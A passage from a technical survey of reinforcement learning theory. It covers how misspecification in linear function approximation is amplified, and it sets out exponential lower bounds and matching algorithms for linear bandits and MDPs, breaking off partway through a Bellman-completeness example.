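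This condition limits the error in each probability separately, so the errors can have a very large sum when there are many possible next states. In a tree with 2^100 leaves and ε = 0.1, the construction uses about 112,000 features, half for each action. Two random vectors in 56,000 dimensions have an inner product of about 0.003 in absolute value. For the last move, half of the leaves have an error of about this size, and these errors add up to about 2 × 10^27. True probabilities sum to 1, so the fitted model is useless for predicting where the agent will go.

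Measuring the error in total variation distance, which is half the summed error over all next states, excludes such models. The transitions into the last level form an identity matrix, up to reordering, because each state-action pair leads to its own leaf. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, recalls that a matrix has full rank if every diagonal entry is larger in size than the rest of its row combined. Suppose such a matrix B sent a nonzero vector c to zero, and let c_r be the largest entry of c in size. In row r, the diagonal term b_rr·c_r would outweigh all the others together, so the row could not sum to zero. If a linear model of the tree has a total variation error below 1/2, its summed error in each row is below 1, so its matrix of transitions into the last level meets this condition and has full rank. The model therefore needs at least 2^(H−1) features, one for each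 leaf. A sample complexity polynomial in d is then exponential in H, so the tree is no longer a counterexample.

Positive results confirm that the stronger condition suffices. As in the simulation lemma, a total variation error of ε changes a Bellman backup by only about Hε. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyze an algorithm that refits the values by least squares before each episode and adds a bonus for directions in feature space that it has rarely tried. When rewards and transitions are within ε of linear, the latter in total variation, its regret over T steps is at most of order

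√(d³H³T) + εdHT,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes to εdH² per episode. For d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.0001 this is 0.2, where the largest possible return is 10. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, assume a generative model and likewise obtain a loss proportional to the total variation error, multiplied by 1/(1−γ)³ and a constant that depends on the features. The misspecification still gets amplified by the horizon, and by the dimension in Jin and colleagues' bound, but the number of samples stays polynomial.

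### A policy class with no error at all

Policy-based learning is hard in this tree even when the policy class contains the optimal policy exactly, and one feature is enough to show this. Let φ be +1 for going left and −1 for going right, and let the agent follow the sign of a weight θ_h at level h. The H−1 signs determine a path, so for every leaf the class contains a policy that reaches it. Choosing among these policies is therefore the same search over leaves as before.

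Away from the path to the reward, both actions in this example are equally good, which arguably makes it degenerate. Du and colleagues' third theorem removes these ties. The root now has a value of 1/2, and each right turn lowers the value by 1/(2H), so always going left earns 1/2. One leaf, whose location is unknown, gives 1 instead. At each level, the optimal policy goes left in every state or in every state but one. The features are points on a sphere, arranged so that a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest by a fixed margin, and the number of such points can be exponential in d. Every state then has a unique best action, which a linear rule selects by a fixed margin. Finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum still takes at least of order min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories.

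If there were only one decision to make, the same assumptions would describe ordinary linear classification, which needs only polynomially many examples. Demonstrations also remove the difficulty. In the one-feature tree, a single run by an expert shows the whole path to the reward, and more generally, an agent that copies an expert with a linear policy needs only polynomially many samples. If Q* were exactly linear and transitions were deterministic, as they are in the tree, a 2013 algorithm by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy would find the optimal policy in polynomially many trajectories.

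### Van Roy and Dong's reply

Earlier work by Van Roy with Daniel Russo had suggested that an accurate linear model does make learning efficient. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, set out to reconcile the two lines of work in the single-step case. Since the features in the construction don't depend on the reward, they contain no information about it. What the construction measures, on this reading, is how good a fit uninformative features can achieve. The requirement d ≥ 8 ln(k)/ε² is equivalent to

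ε√d ≥ √(8 ln k),

and for 2^100 actions the right side is 23.5. A fit no better than that is no evidence that the features are related to the reward.

Conversely, if few features achieve a small error, they must be informative about the reward's location. Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, gives a short volume argument that a matrix of rank n can match the k × k identity to within 1/3 in every entry only if k ≤ 6^n. Each row of the identity is one possible reward function, so with 2^100 actions, fitting every possible reward location to within 1/3 takes at least 39 features. Knowing that 30 features fit the true reward that well therefore rules out some locations.

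Van Roy and Dong also prove that learning is efficient when ε√d is small. Their agent keeps the set of all weight vectors consistent with the rewards so far, meaning that the squared prediction errors over t trials add up to at most ε²t. It then tries the action whose predicted reward varies most across this set. If the prediction varies by 2ε√t or more, the action's feature must point in a direction that earlier trials hardly covered. Adding it to the matrix that accumulates the tried features multiplies the determinant of that matrix by at least 3/2. Because the features have length at most 1, the determinant cannot keep growing at this rate, and the agent runs out of such actions after at most

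N = 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²))

trials. By then the predictions for all actions are narrow enough that the one with the highest optimistic prediction is within 2ε(1+√N) of the best.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, this takes at most 2,763 trials and loses at most 0.11, regardless of the number of actions. For the 55,500 random features with ε = 0.1, the same formula bounds the loss only by 3.7, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

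An error satisfying ε√d ≤ 0.01 is small enough to find an action within 1/4 of the best. Van Roy and Dong chose this round figure for simplicity. The hard example exists at a much larger value, 23.5, and the gap widens as the number of actions grows because uninformative features then fit less well.

The two results are compatible. Du and colleagues showed that a small uniform error does not by itself make learning efficient, even with known transitions, and Van Roy and Dong showed that it does if it is small enough relative to 1/√d. The papers differ more over what to expect in practice. Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces it, and that modern neural networks have very wide final layers. With 10,000 features, the condition ε√d ≤ 0.01 requires an error of at most 0.0001. But features a network has learned from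 rewards are not random, and they may be much more useful than ε and d alone indicate. A guarantee that depends only on ε and d doesn't account for this.

A similar threshold applies to problems with many steps, at least when transitions are deterministic. In *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2020) assume a gap ρ between the Q* values of the best and second-best actions. Their algorithm finds the optimal policy if ε is at most a constant times ρ divided by the square root of the eluder dimension. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no value can be predicted from the earlier ones, and it is about d for linear classes. When rewards are deterministic, the number of trajectories the algorithm needs is at most a constant times the eluder dimension. By extending the tree example, they also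 show that for ρ = 1 no algorithm with polynomial sample complexity can tolerate an ε much above 1/√d.

Assumptions about the weights can also help. In the random construction, the weight vector φ(x*) generally gives every feature a nonzero weight. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) assumes that only s of the d weights are nonzero. Its algorithm lists candidate weight vectors on a fine grid, tries an action for which two candidates predict clearly different rewards, and discards at least one of them based on the observed reward. It finds an action within a constant multiple of ε of the best in about (d/ε)^s queries. For small s, this is far fewer than a number exponential in d. Any learner that achieves a loss of that order still needs a number of queries exponential in s.

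### How close to ε a learner can get

In the original example, the agent misses a reward of 1, which is much larger than ε. Lattimore and colleagues rescale it to find out what happens when the agent wants to be within a smaller tolerance α of the best action. If the hidden reward is α instead of 1, the weight vector αφ(x*) fits it to within ε as long as the inner products are at most ε/α. This looser requirement leaves room for more actions, and the number of queries is at least

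½ exp((d−1)ε²/(8α²)).

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls quickly as the tolerance grows.

| Tolerance α | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (5ε) | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 (10ε) | 134,000 |
| 0.2 (20ε) | 11 |

The RL Theory lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning* give a bound of the same form for discounted MDPs with many actions, with 32 in place of 8. In both bounds, the exponent depends on the ratio of ε√d to α. A learner may have to try almost every action to get a loss close to ε, but it can get a loss within a small multiple of ε√d with few queries if it chooses them by experimental design.

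## The square root of the dimension: the price of efficient learning

Suppose a learner can measure rewards without noise, each action has d features, and the rewards are within ε of a linear function of those features. Lattimore and colleagues proved that measuring at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions is enough to find one whose reward is within about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, that means about 630 measurements and a loss of about 0.03, whether there are a thousand actions or 2^100. Extrapolating from only d measurements can give an error of (d+1)ε, or 101ε here. Measuring about six times as many actions and fitting them by least squares reduces that error to about 15ε.

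### Choosing which actions to measure

Here a stands for both an action and its feature vector. A design ρ assigns weight ρ(a) to each action, and the weights sum to 1. Let G be the matrix Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ. For any action b, the number bᵀG⁻¹b is proportional to the variance that measurement noise would cause in the prediction for b, so a large value means the design covers b's direction poorly.

The weighted average of this number over the actions is exactly d for every design, because Σ ρ(a)aᵀG⁻¹a is the trace of G⁻¹G. Its maximum is therefore at least d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design has a maximum of exactly d. Such a design may need up to d(d+1)/2 actions, or 5,050 when d = 100. If we accept a maximum of 2d instead, 4d log log d + 16 actions are enough. Finding them takes about kd² computing steps when there are k actions to choose from. The learner needs no rewards for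 this, but it must go through the features of every action, which is impossible when there are 2^100 actions.

### Where the square root enters the proof

Write the reward of action a as a·θ + Δ_a, where no Δ_a is larger than ε in size. The learner measures the actions in the design and computes the weighted least-squares fit

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a)(a·θ + Δ_a)a.

The linear part of the rewards gives back θ exactly, so only the deviations Δ_a cause errors. For any action b,

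b·(θ̂ − θ) = Σ ρ(a)Δ_a(bᵀG⁻¹a)

≤ ε Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| (Hölder)

≤ ε √(Σ ρ(a)(bᵀG⁻¹a)²) (Jensen)

= ε √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d).

Hölder's inequality bounds the error by the case where every deviation has size ε and the most harmful sign. Jensen's inequality then replaces an average of absolute values with a root mean square, which is never smaller. The sum under the root is bᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹b, which simplifies to bᵀG⁻¹b. The design keeps this below 2d. The true reward can differ from the linear function by another ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. Choosing the action with the highest prediction therefore gives a reward within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best action's.

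The deviations can add up in this way. Suppose there are 100 basic actions, each with its own feature, and a mixed action for every vector whose 100 coordinates are each +0.1 or −0.1. Measuring only the basic actions, with equal weights, is an optimal design. Suppose also that every basic action has reward ε, the mixed action with all positive coordinates has reward −ε, and every other action has reward zero. The zero function is within ε of all these rewards. But least squares gives each feature a weight of ε and predicts 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε for the all-positive action, an error of 11ε, or exactly (1 + √d)ε. Measuring that action would reveal the error, but there are 2^100 mixed actions, and the measurements of the basic actions don't show which ones to check.

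This upper bound and the lower bound from nearly orthogonal features agree on the scale ε√d but differ in their constants. In the example with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, achieving a loss of 0.05 can take more than 10^21 queries, while the design-based method guarantees a loss of at most 2.85 after about 89,000 measurements.

Both are worst cases over feature maps. For a particular map, let λ_q be the largest value that a linear function can reach on any action while staying between −1 and 1 on q measured actions, when those q are chosen to make this value as small as possible. Lattimore and colleagues show that q measurements are enough to estimate every reward to within slightly more than ε(1 + 2λ_q), but not to within ε(1 + λ_q). This determines, to within a factor of two, how accurately q measurements can estimate all the rewards. They found no matching lower bound for the easier task of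 finding one good action.

### Noisy rewards

When rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat measurements, and regret counts what it loses in the meantime. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm for this case works in phases. In each phase it computes a design over the actions still in contention, takes them in proportion to their weights, fits the rewards by least squares, and drops every action whose prediction is clearly below the highest one. It then doubles the number of measurements for the next phase. If there are at least as many actions as rounds, the regret over n rounds is at most of order

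√(dn log k) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the usual regret from learning, which shrinks as 1/√n per round. The second stays at about ε√d per round, or 0.01 in the example with 100 features. Ignoring constants and the log n, the two are equal when n = log(k)/ε². For a billion actions and ε = 0.001, this is about 21 million rounds, whatever the dimension. Before that point, noise adds more to the regret than misspecification does.

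The algorithm doesn't need to know ε. The extra log n arises because the algorithm runs in roughly log n phases, and each phase may discard the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by a multiple of ε√d. A learner that knows ε can avoid this by eliminating actions more cautiously.

### Many steps with a simulator

The same design also works for discounted problems with a generative model, under the assumption that the Q-function of every policy is within ε of linear. The learner picks a design over state-action pairs. From each pair in it, the learner simulates the current policy many times and averages the returns, extends these averages to all other pairs by least squares, and switches to the greedy policy. After enough rounds, the loss is at most of order

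ε√d/(1−γ)².

In the error bound, the factor √d comes from evaluating each policy, and the two factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), come from approximate policy iteration. The method needs on the order of d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states or actions.

These polynomials can still be very large. With d = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss bound is 100, ignoring constant factors, which equals the highest possible total reward. Reducing ε to 0.00001 lowers the loss bound to 1, but the sample bound is then about 10^20.

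### Learning online

An agent without a simulator can't start from whichever states a design calls for. It also needs protection against errors that multiply from step to step. Suppose it works backwards from the last step, using the values it fits at each step as targets for the step before. If it knows only that Q* is nearly linear, an error of e in one fit adds to the misspecification in the next, where the error can be as large as ε + (ε + e)√(2d). With 100 features, each step multiplies the error by about 14, and ten steps multiply it by more than 10^11.

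If we assume a linear MDP or a low inherent Bellman error, the target at each step is close to linear even if the fit for the following step was wrong, so each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it.

Jin and colleagues assume an approximately linear MDP, and their misspecification term εdHT contains d where the bandit bound has √d. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, recover the square root for a low inherent Bellman error. With d features at each of H steps, values scaled to be at most 1, and ε now standing for the inherent Bellman error, their regret over K episodes is of order

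Hd√K + H√d·εK.

They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the misspecification term is about 0.45% of the largest possible return per episode, compared with 2% for Jin and colleagues' term.

The square root comes from a calculation similar to the bandit proof. After k episodes, the agent allows its weight vector to deviate from the least-squares fit by a radius that includes ε√k to cover misspecification. The effect on a prediction is this radius times the length of the feature vector, measured relative to the data so far. Over K episodes, the squared lengths sum to about d, up to a logarithmic factor, because each new feature vector makes later ones in the same direction shorter by this measure. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths then sum to at most about √(dK), and multiplying by ε√K gives √d·εK.

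Low inherent Bellman error is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP, and it makes exploration harder. The exploration bonus in Jin and colleagues' algorithm makes the value function nonlinear. This is harmless in a linear MDP, but low inherent Bellman error guarantees nothing about backups of nonlinear functions. Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, therefore keeps every value function linear. It searches over the allowed weight vectors for all H steps jointly and picks the combination with the highest predicted value at the start. Zanette and colleagues left open whether this search can be made computationally efficient, and the algorithm needs ε in advance.

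Zero inherent Bellman error neither implies nor follows from the exact form of the simulator result's assumption, which is that every policy has a linear Q-function. When H = 1, ELEANOR reduces to LinUCB with a wider margin for error. LinUCB is a standard algorithm for bandits whose available actions change from round to round. Some extra margin is necessary, since Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which ordinary LinUCB fails under misspecification.

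### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The loss can depend on ε differently if the agent is penalized for deviating from a reference policy, as language models commonly are during fine-tuning on human feedback. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* defines the objective as the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(ηR), where R is its reward. This policy changes smoothly with R, so a small error in R moves the agent only slightly from the optimum, where the objective is flat. An agent whose reward estimates are too high by at most e loses at most ηe². For η = 10 and e = 0.01 this is 0.001, whereas an agent that picks the highest estimate can lose up to e, or 0.01. The two losses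 aren't quite comparable, because the penalized agent is measured against a policy that is also penalized.

For single-step problems, the paper states a regret over T rounds of order

η(d log N + Tε²),

up to logarithms, where N is the number of functions in the class and d is a version of its eluder dimension. For H-step problems, its misspecification term over T episodes is ηH³Tε². In both cases, the algorithm needs ε as an input. If ε is unknown, one can run copies with different guesses and select among them, at some additional cost.

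As stated, the single-step bound has no dimension factor in its misspecification term, but the proof doesn't appear to establish this. It bounds the sum of the agent's squared uncertainties by the dimension alone, but those uncertainties also grow with a confidence radius whose square includes Tε². Including the radius gives a term of order ηdTε² or slightly more, which per round is η times the square of the familiar ε√d. The penalty makes the loss quadratic in the error, but the result is not good evidence that the penalty removes the amplification.

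### Sparse features

When only s of the d weights are nonzero, Dong and Yang's grid-based algorithm achieves a loss below ε√d in bandits. They also give versions that use fewer measurements but have a larger loss. The comparison below uses d = 100, s = 2 and ε = 0.001, and ignores constants and logarithms in the losses and in the sparse methods' measurement counts.

| Method | Loss | Measurements |
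|---|---|---|
| Experimental design, no sparsity | ε√d = 0.01 | about 630 |
| Sparse, fine grid of weights | ε = 0.001 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Sparse, no fine grid | ε√s = 0.0014 | 10,000 |
| Sparse, cheapest version | εs = 0.002 | polynomial in s/ε |

The first sparse method must search all 4,950 pairs of features and about a million weight combinations for each pair. The second avoids the grid of weights but still goes through the pairs, so it also becomes impractical when s is large. Dong and Yang's lower bound, which is exponential in s, applies to any loss of order s^δ·ε with δ below 1. The least demanding version avoids this bound by allowing a loss proportional to s, which still improves on ε√d when s is well below √d.

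Applying the bandit algorithm backwards from the last step is not enough to extend this to many steps. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) proves that estimating every reward to within less than 2ε can require sampling at least 90% of the actions, even with a single feature. A sample-efficient fit therefore doubles the error at each step, which multiplies it by 2^H over H steps.

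Their own algorithm assumes that Q* is within ε of a sparse linear function at each step, and it keeps a separate list of candidate weight vectors for each. In each round, it selects for every step the candidate that predicts the highest average value on the states the agent reaches at that step. It then runs the resulting policy and discards a selected candidate whose predictions disagree with the observed rewards and the next step's predictions. The final policy loses at most 2εH plus terms that shrink with more data and a finer grid. An agent acting greedily on a known estimate of Q* with error ε could lose just as much, so learning the estimate adds nothing to the limiting loss. The number of samples grows as d^s and as the s-th power of the grid's fineness.

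The factor of H is necessary even with one feature. Consider a binary tree in which one of the two actions at each level earns ε and the other nothing. A single feature that depends only on the level fits Q* to within ε whichever actions earn the reward, so it contains no information about them. An agent that can't experiment has to guess and loses about εH/2 on average. Experiments would soon identify the right action at each level, so Du, Yang and Wang group the levels into blocks of C and let only one path through each block earn ε. Achieving a loss of order εH/C then takes a number of samples exponential in C. With a polynomial number of samples, C can be at most logarithmic, so the loss is of order εH up to a logarithmic factor.

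### The Lebesgue constant

Sparsity restricts the weights, but the features can also reduce the amplification. The √d in the bandit proof comes from Jensen's inequality, which is sometimes very loose. Suppose each feature indicates membership in one of d equally weighted groups of actions. Least squares then predicts the average reward of each group, and the sum Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| equals 1 for every action b, but Jensen's inequality bounds it only by √d.

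The largest value of this sum over all b is the Lebesgue constant Λ, a quantity from approximation theory that depends on the features and the data distribution. It is the largest value that a least-squares fit with unlimited data can reach anywhere when the target function stays between −1 and 1. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that Λ determines how much least squares amplifies misspecification. If the target is a linear function plus deviations of at most ε, the fit reproduces the linear function and turns the deviations into something no larger than Λε. The total error is therefore at most (1 + Λ)ε, and for some targets it is at least about (Λ − 1)ε.

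With an optimal design, Λ never exceeds √d, but it can be much smaller. For sines and cosines on an interval with evenly spread data, Λ grows only as log d. With 101 such features it is about 2.9, compared with √101 ≈ 10. Polynomials do worse, and Λ grows roughly as 2^d when a polynomial is fitted through as many equally spaced points as it has coefficients. Maran and Szepesvári argue that this explains why Fourier features tend to work better than polynomials in reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but Λ depends on the data distribution, which changes with the agent's policy.

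*Beyond Least Squares* adds auxiliary features and penalizes only their weights, with penalties chosen to minimize Λ. Penalizing all the weights, as ridge regression does, doesn't solve the problem because it also shrinks the part of the target that the class could have fitted exactly. For polynomials on an interval with evenly spread data, doubling the number of features by adding auxiliary ones reduces the amplification to a constant that doesn't depend on d. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), by the same two researchers, extends the analysis to kernels.

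All these bounds assume that choosing a good action requires accurate values. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies conditions on the problem and the model class under which LinUCB and ε-greedy achieve sublinear regret however large the misspecification is. For example, if three actions have a single feature equal to 1, 2 and 3, and rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the best linear fit is off by up to 0.28. But least squares gives the feature a positive weight whatever the mix of actions in the data, so the greedy choice is always the third action, which has the highest reward.

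## An exactly linear optimal value function that still cannot be learned efficiently

The lower bounds so far rely on features that fit the true values only to within some error ε > 0. With ε = 0, a single-step problem is easy, because the rewards of about d well-chosen actions determine all the other rewards. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that in problems with many steps, finding a good policy can still take a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H, even when Q* is exactly linear in d known features.

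The learner in this result is given the states, the actions and the features of every state-action pair, and it can query a simulator at any of these pairs. It is also told that some weight vector θ* satisfies Q*(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ* for every pair. It only has to return a good action for its current state.

### Rewards too faint to measure

The hard problems are trees again, but with k actions in each state instead of two. Each action a has a unit vector v_a, and any two of them have an inner product between −1/5 and 1/5. One action, a*, is the best in every state the agent can reach. Taking it gives a reward, and the agent can earn nothing afterwards. Before the last step, any other action gives no reward and leads one level down the tree. At the last step, these other actions give a reward of 1 with probability at most p = 2^(−H)/3, and 0 otherwise. An agent that repeats an earlier action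 gets no further reward.

The features at step h and the true weights are

φ(s,a) = (c_h, 2^(H−h+1) σ_{s,a} v_a) and θ* = p(1, v_{a*}),

where c_h is a constant and σ_{s,a} is a scale between 0.2 and 1. At the root the scale is 1, so a* is better than any other action a by

p · 2^H · (1 − v_a·v_{a*}) ≥ (1/3)(4/5) = 4/15.

At the last step the factor 2^H shrinks to 2, and all values are of order p.

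The Bellman equation requires the value of a wrong action a to equal the value of taking a* one step later. Setting the scale in the next state to 0.6 + 2σ_{s,a}(v_a·v_{a′}) for each action a′ ensures this when a′ is the best action. The same formula is used for every a′, whichever action is best, so the features are the same in all k problems and contain no information about a*.

The learner can therefore identify a* only by trying it or by detecting the rewards at the last step. Suppose first that every reward is zero. If the learner makes at most k/4 queries, there is some action that it tries with probability at most 1/4. Now suppose that action is a*. Until the learner tries a*, its observations differ from the all-zero case only if a last-step reward arrives. If the number of queries is also at most (3·2^H − 1)/3.5, the probability that no such reward arrives is at least 3/4. The learner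 therefore neither tries a* nor sees a last-step reward with probability at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

For H = 30, about 4,400 features are enough for the necessary 3.7 billion actions. Any learner that guarantees a loss of at most 0.07 then needs more than 250 million queries on average in the worst case. Noise now makes learning hard, as ε did before. A learner could solve for θ* with linear algebra if it could measure the last-step averages exactly, but each measurement returns only 0 or 1, and it returns 1 less than once in three billion tries.

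The proof needs exponentially many actions, since otherwise the learner could try each one at the root. But a large action set alone does not make a problem hard. Lattimore and colleagues' simulator method works with any number of actions if every policy's Q-function is linear, whereas here only Q* is linear.

Weisz and colleagues also showed that fitting values by least squares, working backwards from the last step, takes on the order of H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/α² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a loss of α. For a fixed short horizon, this is polynomial in d. The number of queries grows exponentially in H because errors multiply from step to step, and the lower bound means no method can avoid such growth entirely.

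### A gap between actions helps only with a simulator

In the tree, the best action is clearly better at the root but only very slightly better at the end. A constant gap ρ between the best and second-best actions in every state makes learning efficient when the learner has a simulator. The learner starts at the last step and estimates all values to within less than ρ/2, which is enough to identify the best action in every state there. It then follows these actions when it estimates values at the step before, so errors do not accumulate.

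Without a simulator, the gap is not enough. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, constructed what they call a leaking complete graph. It has one state for each action, plus a terminal state. The action vectors now have inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. Let q(a,b) = v_a·v_b + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2 for different actions. Before the last step, the agent in state a has these options:

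| Action | Immediate reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| the best action, a* | q(a,a*) | the episode ends |
| repeat a | 1/8 | the episode ends |
| any other action b | −q(a,b)/3 | state b with probability q(a,b), otherwise the end |

In state b the agent's best option is a*, worth v_b·v_{a*} + 1/3. The value of choosing b in state a is therefore

−q(a,b)/3 + q(a,b)(v_b·v_{a*} + 1/3) = q(a,b)(v_b·v_{a*}).

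This value is exactly linear in the unknown v_{a*}, with the known feature vector q(a,b)v_b. Repeating a earns 1/8, a* earns at least 1/6, and any other action earns at most 1/12, so a* is better than every other action by at least 1/24. In state a*, repeating is the best action, and the gap is the same.

The rewards at the last step equal these linear values, so a learner could easily identify v_{a*} from them, but an online learner almost never reaches that step. Each earlier move ends the episode with probability at least 1/2, so for H = 30, at most one episode in about 540 million gets there. With 6,000 features there can be 1.1 billion actions, so finding a* by chance is about as unlikely. Wang and colleagues prove that getting within 0.05 of the optimum takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H.

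The same problem is easy with a simulator that can start in any state, since at most 6,000 exact measurements at the last step determine v_{a*}. A local simulator, which can only return to states the learner has already visited, is also enough. Each attempted move to another state succeeds with probability at least 1/6, so the learner reaches the last step in at most 174 attempts on average. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that revisiting states can get around lower bounds for online learning with linear function approximation.

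It would not help to assume that every state can be reached with certainty by some policy. Wang and colleagues modify the graph so that a* leads to a special state from which the agent can go anywhere, but a learner that does not know a* cannot use this route. They obtain polynomial sample complexity by assuming another condition besides the gap, for example that the features the agent encounters under any policy are not too heavy-tailed in any direction.

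### Deterministic systems

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) assumes deterministic transitions and rewards. Its algorithm keeps the set of Q-functions in a given class that are consistent with its observations. In each state it takes the action with the highest value under any function in the set. If the class contains Q*, the number of episodes with less than optimal reward is at most the eluder dimension of the class. That dimension is at most d for a single d-dimensional weight vector and dH if each of the H steps has its own.

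This is because the agent learns from the last step in an episode at which earlier observations do not yet determine the value of its action. All later values are known exactly, so adding the observed reward to the next state's value gives the exact value at this step too. The agent gains one independent linear equation for θ*, which can happen at most d times. If there is no such step, the agent already knows the value of every action it took, and those actions are optimal because it chose them optimistically.

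Determinism thus allows values to be measured exactly, however small the differences between them. If the last-step rewards in the 30-step tree always equaled their average instead of being 0 or 1, this algorithm would act suboptimally in at most about 4,400 episodes. Du and colleagues' paper on agnostic Q-learning extends its algorithm for deterministic transitions to noisy rewards, but the number of trajectories then grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap. In the tree, ρ is of order 2^(−H), so this number is exponential in H too.

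### When V* is linear as well

Stochastic problems become learnable from polynomially many samples if V* is also linear in known features, as Du and colleagues prove in *Bilinear Classes*. Suppose V*(s) = ψ(s)·w*, and let (θ, w) be a candidate for the two weight vectors. Its Bellman error at (s,a) is

φ(s,a)·θ − r(s,a) − E[ψ(s′)·w] = φ(s,a)·(θ − θ*) − E[ψ(s′)]·(w − w*).

The Bellman error is linear in the 2d unknown differences. A large average error on new data rules out candidates in a direction that earlier data did not cover, and this can happen only about 2d times, up to logarithmic factors. Bilinear classes generalize this property. If only Q* is linear, the Bellman error contains the maximum over a′ of φ(s′,a′)·θ, which is not linear in θ, so the argument fails.

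The learner also discards every candidate for which the maximum of φ(s,a)·θ over actions differs from ψ(s)·w in any state, including states the agent will never visit. In the leaking graph, V*(a) equals v_a·v_{a*} + 1/3 in every non-terminal state except a*, where the formula gives 4/3 but the true value is 1/8. With these features, linearity of V* fails in just one of the 1.1 billion states, and the problem is still exponentially hard.

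In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) prove in general that the number of queries can be exponential, even with a simulator, if Q* and V* are linear only on the states reachable from the start. They conclude that features that fit all states contain information about which states are reachable, and that this information is hard to obtain otherwise. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, so features that fit all states may be difficult to find.

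Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even when the optimal value function is linear everywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the learning problem unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP. The result holds even with deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the dimension and horizon, under a stronger computational hardness assumption.

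### Few actions

The 2021 paper by Weisz and colleagues also reduces the number of actions needed to make a problem hard. The agent must find a hidden corner of an n-dimensional cube, and it constructs each guess over about n steps. The optimal value is a fourth-degree polynomial in the coordinates of the corner, so about n⁴ features make it exactly linear. The number of actions and the exponent of the lower bound are both of order min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)). Replacing each choice among many actions with a sequence of binary choices cannot remove the difficulty in general, because it requires new features, possibly many of them.

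For a fixed number of actions A, a planner called TensorPlan needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/α)^A if V* is linear, or if Q* is linear and transitions are deterministic. With d = 100, H = 10 and α = 0.1, (dH/α)^A is 10^8 for two actions and 10^16 for four. If the features are off by ε, a polynomial number of queries gives a loss of order ε^(1/A) times a polynomial in H and d. With ε = 0.0001, the factor ε^(1/A) is 0.01 for two actions and 0.1 for four. Weisz and colleagues left open whether a polynomial number of queries suffices when only Q* is linear, transitions are stochastic and the number of actions is fixed.

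More recent work has mostly added assumptions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) reviews algorithms for linear Q*. Some need a fully deterministic system, and the others need a gap together with either deterministic dynamics or a local simulator.

### Adding a feature can break completeness

Bellman completeness is another condition that makes exploration efficient. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time online algorithm for problems with linear Bellman completeness and a constant number of actions. Its sample complexity and running time are of order (HdA/α)^(O(A)). The algorithm adds exploration bonuses whose backups remain linear, which avoids the joint search in ELEANOR. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* studies the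 case of deterministic transitions.

But adding a feature can increase the inherent Bellman error, even when it makes the fit to Q* exact. One example is a two-day problem with three states. Nothing happens on the first day, and the state stays the same overnight. On the second day, the agent chooses between actions a and b and earns 0.5 + 0.1g, where g depends on the state and action.

| State | g for action a | g for action b | Larger of the two g | Larger of the two −g |
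|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the only feature is a constant. The best fit to Q* is 0.5 on both days, with ε = 0.1. Backing up a constant from the second day to the first gives the same constant, so the inherent Bellman error is also 0.1 and comes entirely from the second day's rewards.

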